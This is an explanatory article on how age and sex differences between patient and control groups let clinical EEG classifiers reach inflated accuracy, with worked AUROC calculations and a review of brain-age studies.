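# Age as a shortcut in clinical EEG classifiers: how demographic differences inflate apparent accuracy

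## What is an age shortcut in an EEG classifier?

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to diagnose and monitor epilepsy, sleep disorders and other brain conditions, and researchers train computer programs called classifiers to make such diagnoses automatically. A classifier takes an age shortcut when it uses signs of age in the recording to predict a diagnosis that is correlated with age in the dataset. This can happen because the EEG changes as people grow older, and in many clinical datasets the patients are older than the healthy controls. In those datasets, a classifier that identifies older people will also score well at identifying patients.

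The 2026 George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, a yearly contest in medical signal processing, gave a large-scale example. It asked teams to predict from one night's sleep recording whether a person would be diagnosed with cognitive impairment one to six years later. The recordings, which combine EEG with heart, breathing and other signals, came from five US institutions listed in PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*. In *Multimodal PSG-Based Prediction of Cognitive Impairment Using an Interpretable XGBoost Framework*, Romagnoli, Cajal and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,600 of these recordings. On the Challenge's hidden validation set, it scored 0.837 on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When the scoring compared only people of nearly the same age, its score fell to 0.636, a loss of about three fifths of its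 margin over guessing.

Romagnoli and colleagues suspect age confounding. Age and sex were among their classifier's 244 inputs, so it did not have to infer either from the signals. Earlier, in the contest's unofficial opening phase, Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger had placed first of 246 submissions with an AUROC of 0.817. Their entry, described in *The Age is a Strong Baseline*, was the formula "y = age / 100", which ignores the recording. For the official phase, the organisers, PhysioNet Challenge (2026), announced new metrics that condition on age. Most EEG classifiers are not given the patient's age, but they can still use it because the recording contains information about it.

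### Training and scoring

A computer stores a clinical EEG as a long table of voltages. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire et al., 2024), for example, used five minutes of data per person from 19 electrodes, at 250 readings a second. Some classifiers receive features that a researcher has computed from this table, such as the strength of the signal in each frequency band. Others, mostly neural networks, take the voltages more or less raw and learn their own features.

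A classifier learns from a training set of labeled recordings. Each label is a diagnosis that doctors made by reading the EEG or by other means. The program computes a score for a recording, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, often many times. Researchers keep back a test set to estimate how well the classifier does on recordings it has not seen, and often a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which they split the recordings into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set.

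AUROC, a score used throughout this literature, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. For example, a classifier might use a person's age as the score for three patients aged 80, 74 and 66 and three controls aged 75, 65 and 50. The 80-year-old outscores all three controls, and the other two patients each outscore two. Patients therefore score higher in seven of the nine patient-control pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.78. Only two pairs are less than two years apart, 74 against 75 and 66 against 65. The patient scores higher in one of them, so the AUROC for these pairs is 0.5, which is chance.

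Balanced accuracy needs a cut-off because it counts decisions. It is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that the classifier gets right. With a cut-off at 70 years, the toy classifier gets two of three patients and two of three controls right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Ordinary accuracy is the same here, but the two measures can differ when one group is much larger. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 clinical tasks, includes an epilepsy task with 1,651 recordings from people with epilepsy and 390 from people without. A program that answered "epilepsy" every time would be right on 81 percent of these recordings, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the average of 100 percent and zero.

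### Why training finds the shortcut

Age is a confounder in these datasets because it is associated with the diagnosis and also affects the recording. Dementia becomes more common with age, and the rhythms and background of the EEG change with age even in healthy people. The recording therefore contains information about age, which in turn helps predict the diagnosis.

The consequence is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose that, for people of any given age, the EEGs of patients and controls were indistinguishable. The best possible prediction from a recording $x$ would then be

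$$P(\text{patient} \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(\text{patient} \mid \text{age } a)\; P(\text{age } a \mid x).$$

The last factor is an estimate of age from the recording, and the one before it is the share of patients among people of that age in the training data. Multiplying the two and summing over all ages gives a prediction that can score far above chance, even though by assumption the EEG contains no information about the disease beyond what age explains. Since no other rule has a lower expected error, a sufficiently flexible classifier will approach this one given enough data. Real recordings usually do contain some signs of disease, and a trained classifier will combine them with signs of age in whatever proportion lowers the error most. The "patient" and "control" labels don't indicate which differences between the two groups are medically interesting.

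Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. One of the paper's examples has almost the same structure as the formula above, with the hospital in place of age. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

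A test set usually can't reveal a shortcut like this. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had been using position. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test picture with the same layout could show which one the network had learned.

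Randomly splitting an EEG dataset into training and test parts does not expose an age shortcut. If patients are ten years older than controls in the whole cohort, they are about ten years older in both parts, so a rule based on age works equally well in each. Collecting more recordings in the same way doesn't change this, and testing at another hospital may not either, if the patients there are also older than the controls. To tell whether a classifier relies on age or on signs of the disease, researchers need a comparison in which age and diagnosis are not correlated.

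### How the ages come apart

Controls end up younger than patients because of how they are recruited. Healthy volunteers tend to be people who are easy to reach, such as students, hospital staff and patients' relatives. Musaeus, Engedal and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the left temporal microstate are a sign of cognitive decline*, studied people at six Nordic memory clinics and recruited controls from patients' families, hospital employees and through advertisements. The controls averaged 66.4 years old, the patients with mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline that leaves daily independence intact) 70.2, and the patients with Alzheimer's disease 75.5.

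Musaeus and colleagues noticed the age gap and reran the analysis without the 18 youngest of their 135 controls. Accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from controls barely changed, from 62.7 to 62.8 percent. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if the controls' ages followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, dropping the 18 youngest would raise their average age by only about two years, leaving about seven of the original nine years of difference.

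An age gap can appear even when neither group is made up of volunteers. Brookshire and colleagues drew both of their groups from the files of a single memory clinic in California. One group was 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia, and the other was 49 people who complained of memory trouble but showed no measurable impairment. The groups had the same number of men and women, but the average age was 73.9 in the dementia group and 63.9 in the other. People who worry about their memory but have no impairment are generally younger than people with dementia. The CAUEEG dataset, from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul, has a similar gap. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) gives average ages of 65.1 for its normal group and 76.6 for its dementia group.

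Age differences between classes also arise in hospital archives, where no one was recruited for research. The most widely used archive is the Temple University Hospital Abnormal EEG Corpus (TUAB), which is used to train classifiers to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. It holds 2,993 recordings of people between seven days and 96 years old, with conditions that include epilepsy, stroke, depression and Alzheimer's disease (Gemein, Schirrmeister et al., *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*, 2020). Several of these conditions become more common late in life. Bindra and Panwar (*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, 2026) found that people with abnormal recordings were older than those with normal ones, but matching on age and sex lowered a simple classifier's balanced accuracy only from 0.752 to 0.715. An age gap makes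 the shortcut possible, but how much a classifier's score depends on it varies considerably between datasets.

The widest age gaps come from pooling groups of participants. *Age-related changes in EEG signal using triple correlation values* used 34 healthy young adults (average age 28.1) from one Japanese hospital, and 50 healthy elderly people (average age 73.0) and dementia patients from an institution in another city. The young group makes sense in a study of ageing. But if someone later merged all 84 healthy people into one control group to train a dementia classifier, the controls' average age would be about 55, and more than a third of them would come from a hospital that supplied no patients.

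The source of the recordings matters as much as the ages do. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five EEG foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. A simple classifier used only the models' internal representations to identify which of two datasets, one Western and one Korean, a recording came from. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 with every model, and fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels. The experiment can't separate the effects of equipment, processing and population. Whichever is responsible, if the patients in a pooled cohort come mostly from one source and the controls from another, the source is a shortcut too, and matching people on age would not remove it.

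### Subject leakage is a separate fault

Subject leakage is a better-known cause of inflated scores in EEG classifiers. Fixing it does not remove the age shortcut, although it is easy to think it does. Researchers often cut each person's recording into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. If they then split the segments at random, the training and test sets will contain segments from the same person. Segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, so a classifier can recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them in training.

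Brookshire and colleagues measured its effect by changing only how they split the data. They cut the recordings of 98 memory-clinic patients into two-second segments and trained a published network design to separate the Alzheimer's group from the comparison group. When segments were assigned at random to the training and test sets, test accuracy was 99.8 percent. When each person's segments were kept in the same set, it was 53.0 percent, and the confidence interval (43.1 to 64.8) included chance. In a second dataset, where the task was to find segments that contained an epileptic seizure, the same change reduced accuracy from 79.1 to 65.1 percent. They also surveyed 63 published studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify disorders, and found that only 17 clearly avoided the problem.

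Practice has since improved, and Kastrati and colleagues evaluate every task in their benchmark on people the model has not seen. But inflated results still appear. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) describe a chronic-stress dataset of 17 people. An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on this dataset, the best of four random splits, with the same people in the training and test sets. When Lin and colleagues put each person in only one of the two sets, three foundation models and five older methods all scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

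Splitting the data by person removes leakage, because the classifier is tested only on people it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't remove the age difference between groups. In the memory-clinic data, the Alzheimer's patients are on average ten years older than the comparison group however the data are split, so whatever a classifier learns about older brains in training also applies to the test set. Lin and colleagues note that a high score on unseen people may reflect a real marker of the disease, stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the label in that cohort, or both. Age is a clear example of such a trait.

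The 53 percent result also shows that a classifier doesn't always exploit an age difference between groups. If the ages in those two groups were roughly bell-shaped, labeling everyone over 67 an Alzheimer's patient would have been right about 72 percent of the time. The network, trained on fewer than a hundred people, did far worse, so it can't have made much use of the ten-year gap. A network that was better at reading age from the EEG could have scored higher on the same honest split without being any better at detecting Alzheimer's disease.

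## How does an EEG reveal a person's age and sex?

The age information in an EEG is easiest to see in the power spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. A computer can break any stretch of voltage readings into smooth waves of different frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz, cycles per second). The power at a frequency is proportional to the square of that wave's size. Sarisik, Popovic and colleagues (2024), in *EEG-based Signatures of Schizophrenia, Depression, and Aberrant Aging*, computed the power at every whole frequency from 1 to 70 Hz at each of 19 electrodes, which gave 1,330 numbers per recording. Researchers usually group the frequencies into bands: delta (below about 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12), beta (12 to 30) and gamma (above 30).

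In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, the spectrum looks like a downward slope with a hump on it. The slope is the aperiodic component, a smooth background that is strongest at low frequencies and doesn't come from any particular rhythm. The hump is the alpha rhythm, which is strongest at the back of the head. Other rhythms add smaller humps. On logarithmic axes the background is close to a straight line, so the spectrum $S(f)$ is approximately

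$$\log_{10} S(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f + \text{peaks}.$$

The offset $b$ is the height of the line at 1 Hz, where $\log_{10} f$ is zero. The exponent $\chi$ (chi) is the steepness of the line. The background at 20 Hz has about 1/32 of the power it has at 2 Hz if $\chi$ is 1.5, and about 1/16 if $\chi$ is 1.2.

### What changes with age

The best-known change with age is that the alpha rhythm slows. Its peak frequency falls gradually from 10–11 Hz at around age 30 to 8–9 Hz by age 80, according to Sun, Milton and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Learning–Based Sleep Electroencephalographic Brain Age Index and Dementia Risk*. The rhythm also gets weaker, according to Otero, Carriel-Rubilar and colleagues (2026) in *Source-space EEG alpha activity reveals brain age gaps due to neurodegeneration*.

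The aperiodic component tends to flatten across adulthood, so $\chi$ gets smaller. This affects even a classifier that receives only the power in each band. In the example above, the drop in $\chi$ from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the power at 20 Hz relative to 2 Hz, although no rhythm has changed. As alpha slows and its peak moves from 10 Hz towards 8 Hz, part of the peak crosses into the theta band and raises measured theta power. A single band power can therefore carry several signs of age at once. Bindra and Panwar found that how much diagnostic classifiers depend on the aperiodic part varies from task to task.

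Age-related changes are spread over the EEG spectrum, so a model estimates age more accurately from the whole spectrum than from the frequency of the alpha peak alone. *Estimating chronological age from the electrical activity* (2025) showed this in 60 healthy adults aged 20 to 78, using the range from 0.1 to 45 Hz as the whole spectrum.

The effect of age on slow activity in awake adults is less clear. Some studies have found that delta and theta power fall with age, and others that they rise. In Sarisik and colleagues' model, more delta power meant a higher predicted age. The disagreement between studies matters because brain disease often increases slow activity.

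Sleep recordings also contain signs of age. Deep sleep has many large slow waves, and lighter sleep has spindles, which are short bursts at roughly 11 to 15 Hz. In older people, the slow waves are reduced and the spindles are smaller, shorter and less frequent, according to earlier research reviewed in *Brain Age from the Electroencephalogram of Sleep* (Sun, Paixao and colleagues, 2018).

### How accurately can a model predict age?

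Sun and colleagues then measured how well the sleep EEG predicts age. They used 2,621 overnight recordings of adults aged 18 to 80 from Massachusetts General Hospital. They computed 102 features for each 30 seconds of sleep and averaged them within each of the five sleep stages, which gave 510 numbers per night. They trained a model, essentially a weighted sum of these numbers, on 1,343 people without neurological or psychiatric disease. On 1,089 other healthy people, its predictions were off by 8.1 years on average and had a correlation of 0.81 with true age.

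Most of the information about age came from the shape of the brain waves. When Sun and colleagues gave the model only summary measures of sleep, such as the time spent in each stage, its average error on the full test set was 23.5 years, compared with 8.5 years with the EEG features. The model also worked with only the two frontal electrodes, though the error for healthy people rose from 8.1 to 10.1 years.

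The hospital model could also estimate age from recordings made elsewhere, though less accurately. Sun and colleagues applied it to 1,760 people in the Sleep Heart Health Study, each of whom had two recordings about five years apart. The average error was 8.8 years at the first visit and 9.2 at the second, and the correlations with true age were 0.61 and 0.56. The model tracked the ageing of the group much better than that of individuals. Predicted ages rose by an average of 4.3 years between visits, compared with a true increase of 5.2, but the standard deviation of that change was 10.3 years, so many people's predicted age must have gone down.

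Age estimates from waking EEG have errors of a similar size. *Predicting Age From Brain EEG Signals* (Al Zoubi, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reported an average error of 6.87 years in 468 people. In *Brain Age Revisited*, Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the normal recordings in TUAB, the Temple University hospital archive, and reported an error of 6.60 years on people who were not in the training data.

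These errors are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how much participants' ages vary. Al Zoubi and colleagues had a smaller average error than Sun and colleagues but a weaker correlation between predicted and true age, 0.60 against 0.81. Their participants were mostly young adults, with an average age of 34.8, and their published figures imply a standard deviation in age of only about 11 years. In a group like that, guessing the average age for everyone would also give a fairly small error.

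Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, allow for this by reporting how much each model improves on guessing the average. NeuroAtlas is a benchmark of EEG models with 42 datasets and about 260,000 hours of recordings, and one of its tasks is to predict age from sleep EEG. For the foundation models, they left the pretrained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout of age on top, which is called probing. The models did encode age, but no EEG foundation model was consistently best. Among 26 models, only a feature-based model by Sun and colleagues, built specifically for brain age, ranked in the top three more often than chance on both error and correlation.

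The foundation models also did poorly on datasets from which the readout had seen no labelled examples, partly because age distributions differ between datasets. Predicting age in years for a new hospital is therefore harder than the within-dataset scores suggest. But training and test sets usually come from the same collection, so within-dataset performance is the relevant measure for an age shortcut.

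Some of the age information may not come from the brain. The review *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in aging clock models* (2023) describes a deep network that predicts age. Two of its important inputs were whether the eyes were open and the activity at the frontal electrodes. Those electrodes sit just above the eyes and pick up eye movements.

### Sex is decodable too

Neurologists can't normally tell a man's EEG from a woman's by eye, but neural networks can do it fairly well. Van Putten, Olbrich and Arns reported an accuracy of more than 80 percent in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (2018). Jochmann and colleagues reached 81 percent on clinical recordings in *Sex-related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers* (2023), and then tried to find out where the information came from.

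Some of the information about sex came from the heart, whose electrical field reaches the scalp electrodes. Jochmann and colleagues found that their network was using this contamination. Sex was still detectable after they removed heart signals and other artefacts, and even after they shuffled the time points of the recordings, which destroys every waveform and rhythm but preserves how voltages vary together across the scalp. The remaining information could therefore reflect anatomy as much as brain activity.

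Like age, sex can become a shortcut if the proportion of men differs between the groups. In the study by Sarisik and colleagues, about 63 percent of the schizophrenia patients were men, compared with 39 percent of the patients with depression. Labelling every man as having schizophrenia and every woman as having depression would have given a balanced accuracy of about 62 percent. The study's EEG classifier for separating the two diagnoses scored 63 percent. We can't tell from the score alone whether the classifier used sex.

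### Does disease look like ageing?

If a brain disease changed the EEG exactly as extra years of age do, an age cue would also be a sign of the disease. Researchers study this with the brain-age gap. They train a model to predict age in healthy people, apply it to patients, and subtract each patient's true age from the predicted one. A gap of +5 years means the recording resembles that of a healthy person five years older than the patient. The review *When Age Is More Than a Number* states that the gap measures disease only if the disease and ageing affect similar brain regions.

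The gap has a statistical problem that can look like a finding. When a recording gives only partial information about age, the best prediction lies closer to the average age of the training group than the true age does. For a least-squares linear model that explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in age, the expected gap is

$$E[\text{gap} \mid \text{age}] = -(1 - R^2)\,(\text{age} - \text{average age}).$$

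Sarisik and colleagues' age model explained 46 percent of the variance in age. Without a correction, it would be expected to underestimate the age of a healthy person 20 years older than the average by about 11 years. A patient group older than the training group would then seem to have brains that are young for their age, for no biological reason. Most studies estimate this age-related error in healthy people and subtract it.

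#### Younger-looking patients

Gemein and colleagues (2023) made this correction and still found a negative gap. Their network, trained only on normal recordings, underestimated age by an average of one year in people with normal EEGs and five years in people with pathological EEGs. Its average error was also larger for the pathological group, at 12.85 years compared with 6.60 for the normal group.

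Gemein and colleagues then tested whether the gap between a patient's actual age and the age predicted from their EEG could be used for diagnosis. Because a pathological EEG might look either too old or too young, they chose a lower and an upper threshold and called a recording pathological if its gap fell outside them. This gave a balanced accuracy of 53.4 percent, not significantly better than chance. A simple cut-off on actual age did beat chance, so in this archive a patient's age was more useful for diagnosis than the gap.

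The same study followed people with several recordings. Comparing 245 people whose EEGs were always normal with 1,321 whose EEGs were always pathological gave a balanced accuracy of 51.2 percent. The figure was 53.0 percent for the 133 people whose EEGs went from normal to pathological, and 54.4 percent for the 136 whose EEGs went from pathological to normal. None of these results was significantly above chance. Gemein and colleagues conclude that the gap is mostly a stable trait of the person and does not change with the onset of disease or recovery from it. *Reconsidering Brain Age* makes a similar case from MRI scans: people with low birth weight had brains that looked older, but repeated scans gave no evidence that they were ageing faster.

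The Temple result has three limitations. The people with normal EEGs were patients who had some reason to be tested at a hospital, rather than healthy volunteers. The correction left some trend with age, so older people's ages were still underestimated, and this could account for part of the five years. The recorded ages are also unreliable, which is a problem for anyone matching patients on age in this archive. Gemein and colleagues compared the age in the file header, the age in the medical report and the age implied by the dates. They excluded recordings where these differed by more than a year, reducing TUAB from 2,993 recordings to 2,647.

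A larger analysis from 2025, *Neurologically altered brain activity may not look like aged brain activity*, nevertheless found the negative gap again in two archives. It used spectral power from 900 people with neurological conditions and 1,254 controls in TUAB. It also used the CAUEEG data from Seoul, with 417 people with mild cognitive impairment, 311 with dementia and 459 controls. In both archives, models trained on the controls systematically underestimated the patients' ages. This happened because disease altered different frequencies in different ways, and the combination did not match the pattern of healthy ageing. The study concludes that the sign of an EEG brain-age gap may not indicate anything meaningful about ageing.

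Slow activity is a plausible source of the mismatch. Al Zoubi and colleagues cite research showing that delta activity at the back of the head declines in healthy ageing, and that patients with dementia have more theta activity than healthy people. If a model has learned to associate less slow activity with older age, extra slow activity caused by disease will lower the predicted age. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because findings on slow activity in healthy adults conflict.

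#### Older-looking patients

A model restricted to the alpha rhythm gives the opposite result, which fits this account because alpha slows and weakens in both ageing and dementia. Otero and colleagues trained such a model on data from 1,228 people aged 50 to 90 in ten countries. The gap was larger in people with mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, and largest in those with Alzheimer's disease.

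The differences were modest, however, and the groups overlapped a great deal. The model explained only 21 percent of the variance in age, and its average error of 6.22 years was only slightly better than guessing the average age for everyone. Otero and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a person's gap was economic inequality in their country, not their diagnosis. They checked that recording quality and the number of electrodes did not explain this, but people in different countries were also recorded at different sites. Zare could identify almost perfectly which of two datasets a recording came from, so some effect of the site is hard to exclude.

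The best evidence that an older-looking EEG is medically meaningful comes from sleep recordings. In the 2018 hospital data, 189 people with neurological or psychiatric diseases had a gap about five years larger than that of healthy people. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues is more convincing because it followed people over time. It pooled data on 7,105 people from five community cohorts who did not have dementia when their sleep was recorded. After adjustment for age, sex and several other factors, each ten-year increase in the gap was associated with a 39 percent higher risk of later dementia. After further adjustment for the main genetic risk factor, the increase in risk was 22 percent.

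So the sleep gap contains information about dementia beyond chronological age, but it isn't a good test for one person. A ten-year gap is not much larger than the model's ordinary error, and the measurement varies from night to night. *Night-to-Night Variability of Sleep Electroencephalography-Based Brain Age Measurements* (2020) calculated that if someone's gap averages eight years or more over four nights, there is a 90 percent chance that the true gap is at least four years.

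NeuroAtlas directly tests how well the gap separates healthy from cognitively impaired people of the same age. Kontras and colleagues trained models on healthy people, then applied them to age-matched healthy and impaired groups from the 2026 PhysioNet Challenge data. Matching also avoids the statistical problem described above, because both groups then have the same expected error. With the model by Sun and colleagues, the average gap was 1.99 years higher in the impaired group, and the AUROC was 0.592. One EEG foundation model, NeuroLM, had the same AUROC and a difference of 1.72 years. Most of the others were close to chance.

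If the gaps in both groups are roughly bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.592 means the two-year difference is only about a third of the standard deviation within each group. Being older predicted cognitive impairment far better than having an EEG that looked old for one's age. The formula "age / 100" scored 0.817 in the Challenge's opening phase, where the groups were not matched.

#### When the age cue points the wrong way

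Where disease and ageing change the EEG differently, an age cue reflects only how common a diagnosis is among people of that age in the dataset, not whether a particular person has it. Where they change it in the same direction, as with alpha frequency, the cue is ambiguous. An alpha peak at 8.5 Hz is ordinary at age 80 but unusual at 35, so a classifier without information about the person's age can't determine whether the peak is normal for them.

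Psychiatric diagnoses are a useful test because patients needn't be older than controls. In the study by Sarisik and colleagues, the 250 people with schizophrenia averaged 36.5 years, the 240 with depression 44.3 and the 245 controls 47.0. The age model was off by an average of 8.7 years in the controls. The gap between predicted and actual age did not differ significantly between either patient group and the controls, although it was higher in schizophrenia than in depression. Controls whose EEGs made them look older than they were tended to get somewhat higher schizophrenia scores from the diagnostic classifier (a correlation of 0.23), so the signs of ageing and schizophrenia partly overlapped.

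The classifier for schizophrenia against depression shows what this can do to individual patients. Sarisik and colleagues had tried to remove age beforehand, by estimating its linear effect on each feature in the controls and correcting everyone's features accordingly. Yet the results by age were lopsided:

| Age | Schizophrenia patients classified correctly | Depression patients classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
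|---|---|---|---|
| 16–25 | 98% | 0% | 49% |
| 26–35 | 97% | 18% | 58% |
| 36–45 | 71% | 34% | 53% |
| 46–55 | 9% | 87% | 48% |
| 56–65 | 0% | 98% | 49% |

The classifier labeled nearly everyone under 36 as schizophrenic and nearly everyone over 45 as depressed. Its overall balanced accuracy was 63 percent, but it was close to 50 percent in four of the five age bands. Sarisik and colleagues suggest that the electrical signature of these illnesses becomes diluted as patients get older. Dilution could explain why a classifier misses older patients with schizophrenia, but not why this one misclassified every depressed patient under 26. The simpler explanation is that information about age remained after the correction and the classifier used it.

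## How much apparent accuracy can an age difference produce by itself?

If a classifier ranked people only by age, its AUROC would depend only on the ages of the patients and controls. Most papers report the mean and standard deviation (SD) of age for each group, which are enough to estimate this AUROC if the ages in each group roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. These estimates don't measure the performance of any actual EEG classifier.

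### The AUROC of age alone

Suppose the patients have average age $m_1$ and SD $s_1$, and the controls have average age $m_0$ and SD $s_0$. The AUROC of age is then the probability that a random patient's age minus a random control's age is above zero. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its average here is $m_1 - m_0$ and its variance is $s_1^2 + s_0^2$, so

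$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. It is 0.50 at $z = 0$, 0.84 at $z = 1$ and 0.98 at $z = 2$. The formula does not include the proportion of patients in the dataset.

The CAUEEG data from Seoul are a good example because the age gap is large and the groups are well documented. According to Kim, Youn and Paik (2023) in *Deep learning-based EEG analysis to classify normal, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia*, neurologists labelled a person normal only if that person scored within one SD of the norm for their age and education on a battery of cognitive tests. Older people were not marked down simply for being older, but the dementia group is still much older than the normal group, at 76.6 ± 8.1 years against 65.1 ± 9.5 in *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen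 EEG Foundation-Model Representations*.

The age gap is 11.5 years and the square root of $8.1^2 + 9.5^2$ is about 12.5, so $z$ is 0.92. Age alone therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.82. For comparison, the classifiers in *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis* (2026) scored 0.778 to 0.814 when separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in CAUEEG.

Classifying people by a single age cut-off also works well. With the cut-off at 71 years, about 73 percent of the normal group would fall below it and 76 percent of the dementia group above it, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74.

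Sampling error is modest with 764 recordings. The 95 percent interval is about ±0.03, based on a variance formula in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. The true interval is probably a little wider because some patients contributed more than one recording.

The strength of the age cue depends on which diagnoses are being compared. *EEG-MSAF* (Hasan, Lind and colleagues, 2025) reports an average age of 73.7 ± 7.9 years for the CAUEEG group with mild cognitive impairment. By the same formula, age alone would separate that group from the normal group with an AUROC of 0.76, but would separate it from the dementia group with an AUROC of only 0.60.

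The next table applies the formula to other age gaps, with an SD of 9 years in both groups. The balanced accuracies use a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average ages.

| Age gap | AUROC of age alone (calculated) | Balanced accuracy of one cut-off (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 5 years | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 10 years | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 15 years | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The accuracy that age alone can produce depends on the difference in mean age between the groups relative to the spread of ages within them. Ten years is a large difference between two groups of retired people, but in groups with an SD of 20 years it would give an AUROC of only 0.64.

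### How far real ages depart from the formula

Ages are never exactly normally distributed, and Hasan and colleagues rejected normality in each of the three CAUEEG groups. With more than 300 recordings per group, such a test can detect small departures, so we can't judge from the rejection alone how wrong 0.82 might be.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, checked the formula on age. Among 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack, age predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.759. The formula gave 0.760, and a second version, which assumes that ages are equally spread out in both groups, gave 0.790. Austin and Steyerberg also simulated thousands of datasets with other distributions. The predictions were most accurate when the variable was spread evenly over a range and least accurate when it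 was log-normal, with a long tail on one side.

Age limits cause a different problem. Suppose a study drew on the CAUEEG population but excluded everyone under 60. It would lose about 30 percent of the normal group and only 2 percent of the dementia group. The normal group's average age would rise to about 70, the age gap between the groups would shrink to about seven years, and the AUROC of age alone would fall to 0.76. The formula still works here if it uses the averages and SDs of the people included, but it gives the wrong AUROC if it uses those of the full cohort.

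The formula allows the two groups to have different SDs, but it assumes that the classifier always treats older people as more likely to be patients. If patients and controls had the same average age but patients' ages varied much more, the formula would give 0.5, but a classifier could still beat chance by flagging both the very young and the very old. This might matter in a hospital archive that includes infants and people in their nineties. It makes no difference in CAUEEG. Ages vary less in the dementia group, so at some extreme age the odds should turn back towards "normal", but with these numbers that age is about 144.

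### When the classifier has to read age from the EEG

A classifier that receives only the recording can only estimate age imperfectly. Suppose its estimate equals true age plus a random error with an SD of 8 years, independent of age and diagnosis. The error adds $8^2 = 64$ to the variance in each group. For CAUEEG, the denominator grows from 12.5 to 16.8 and the AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.75. About four fifths of the margin over chance remains, because an 8-year error is no larger than the spread of ages within a group.

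An SD of 8 years corresponds to an average absolute error of about 6.4 years. This seems reasonable for a waking EEG, since Gemein and colleagues reported an error of 6.60 years for normal recordings in the Temple archive. It may still be somewhat optimistic, because such models' predictions lean towards the average age, so the published error understates how much age information is missing. For a least-squares linear model, dividing the error by the correlation between predicted and true age corrects for this. The sleep model by Sun and colleagues had an average absolute error of 8.1 years (an SD of about 10) and a correlation of 0.81, which gives a corrected SD of about 12.5 years. A model of that quality would get an AUROC of 0.70 from CAUEEG's age gap.

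The assumption that the error is unrelated to diagnosis is harder to defend. The network trained by Gemein and colleagues underestimated age by four years more in people with pathological EEGs than in people with normal ones. If dementia had the same effect in CAUEEG, the gap in estimated age would be 7.5 years instead of 11.5, and the AUROC with the 8-year error would be 0.67.

This last figure applies to a program that uses estimated age as its score. A classifier trained to predict the diagnosis could learn to recognise the mismatch, and would then use signs of both disease and age.

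### Combining age with a real sign of disease

When a classifier uses signs of both age and disease, its score depends on how the two combine. Suppose that an age score and a disease score are independent and normally distributed within each group, and that each has the same SD in patients as in controls. If $d$ is the difference between a score's group means divided by its SD, that score alone has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

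The best way to combine the scores is to standardise them, multiply each by its own $d$, and add. The group averages of the combined score differ by $d_{\text{age}}^2 + d_{\text{disease}}^2$, and its variance is the same number. Dividing the difference by the SD gives

$$d_{\text{overall}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{age}}^2 + d_{\text{disease}}^2}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{overall}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{age}}^2 + d_{\text{disease}}^2}{2}}\right).$$

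Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression from Su and Liu's more general formula (1993) in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*.

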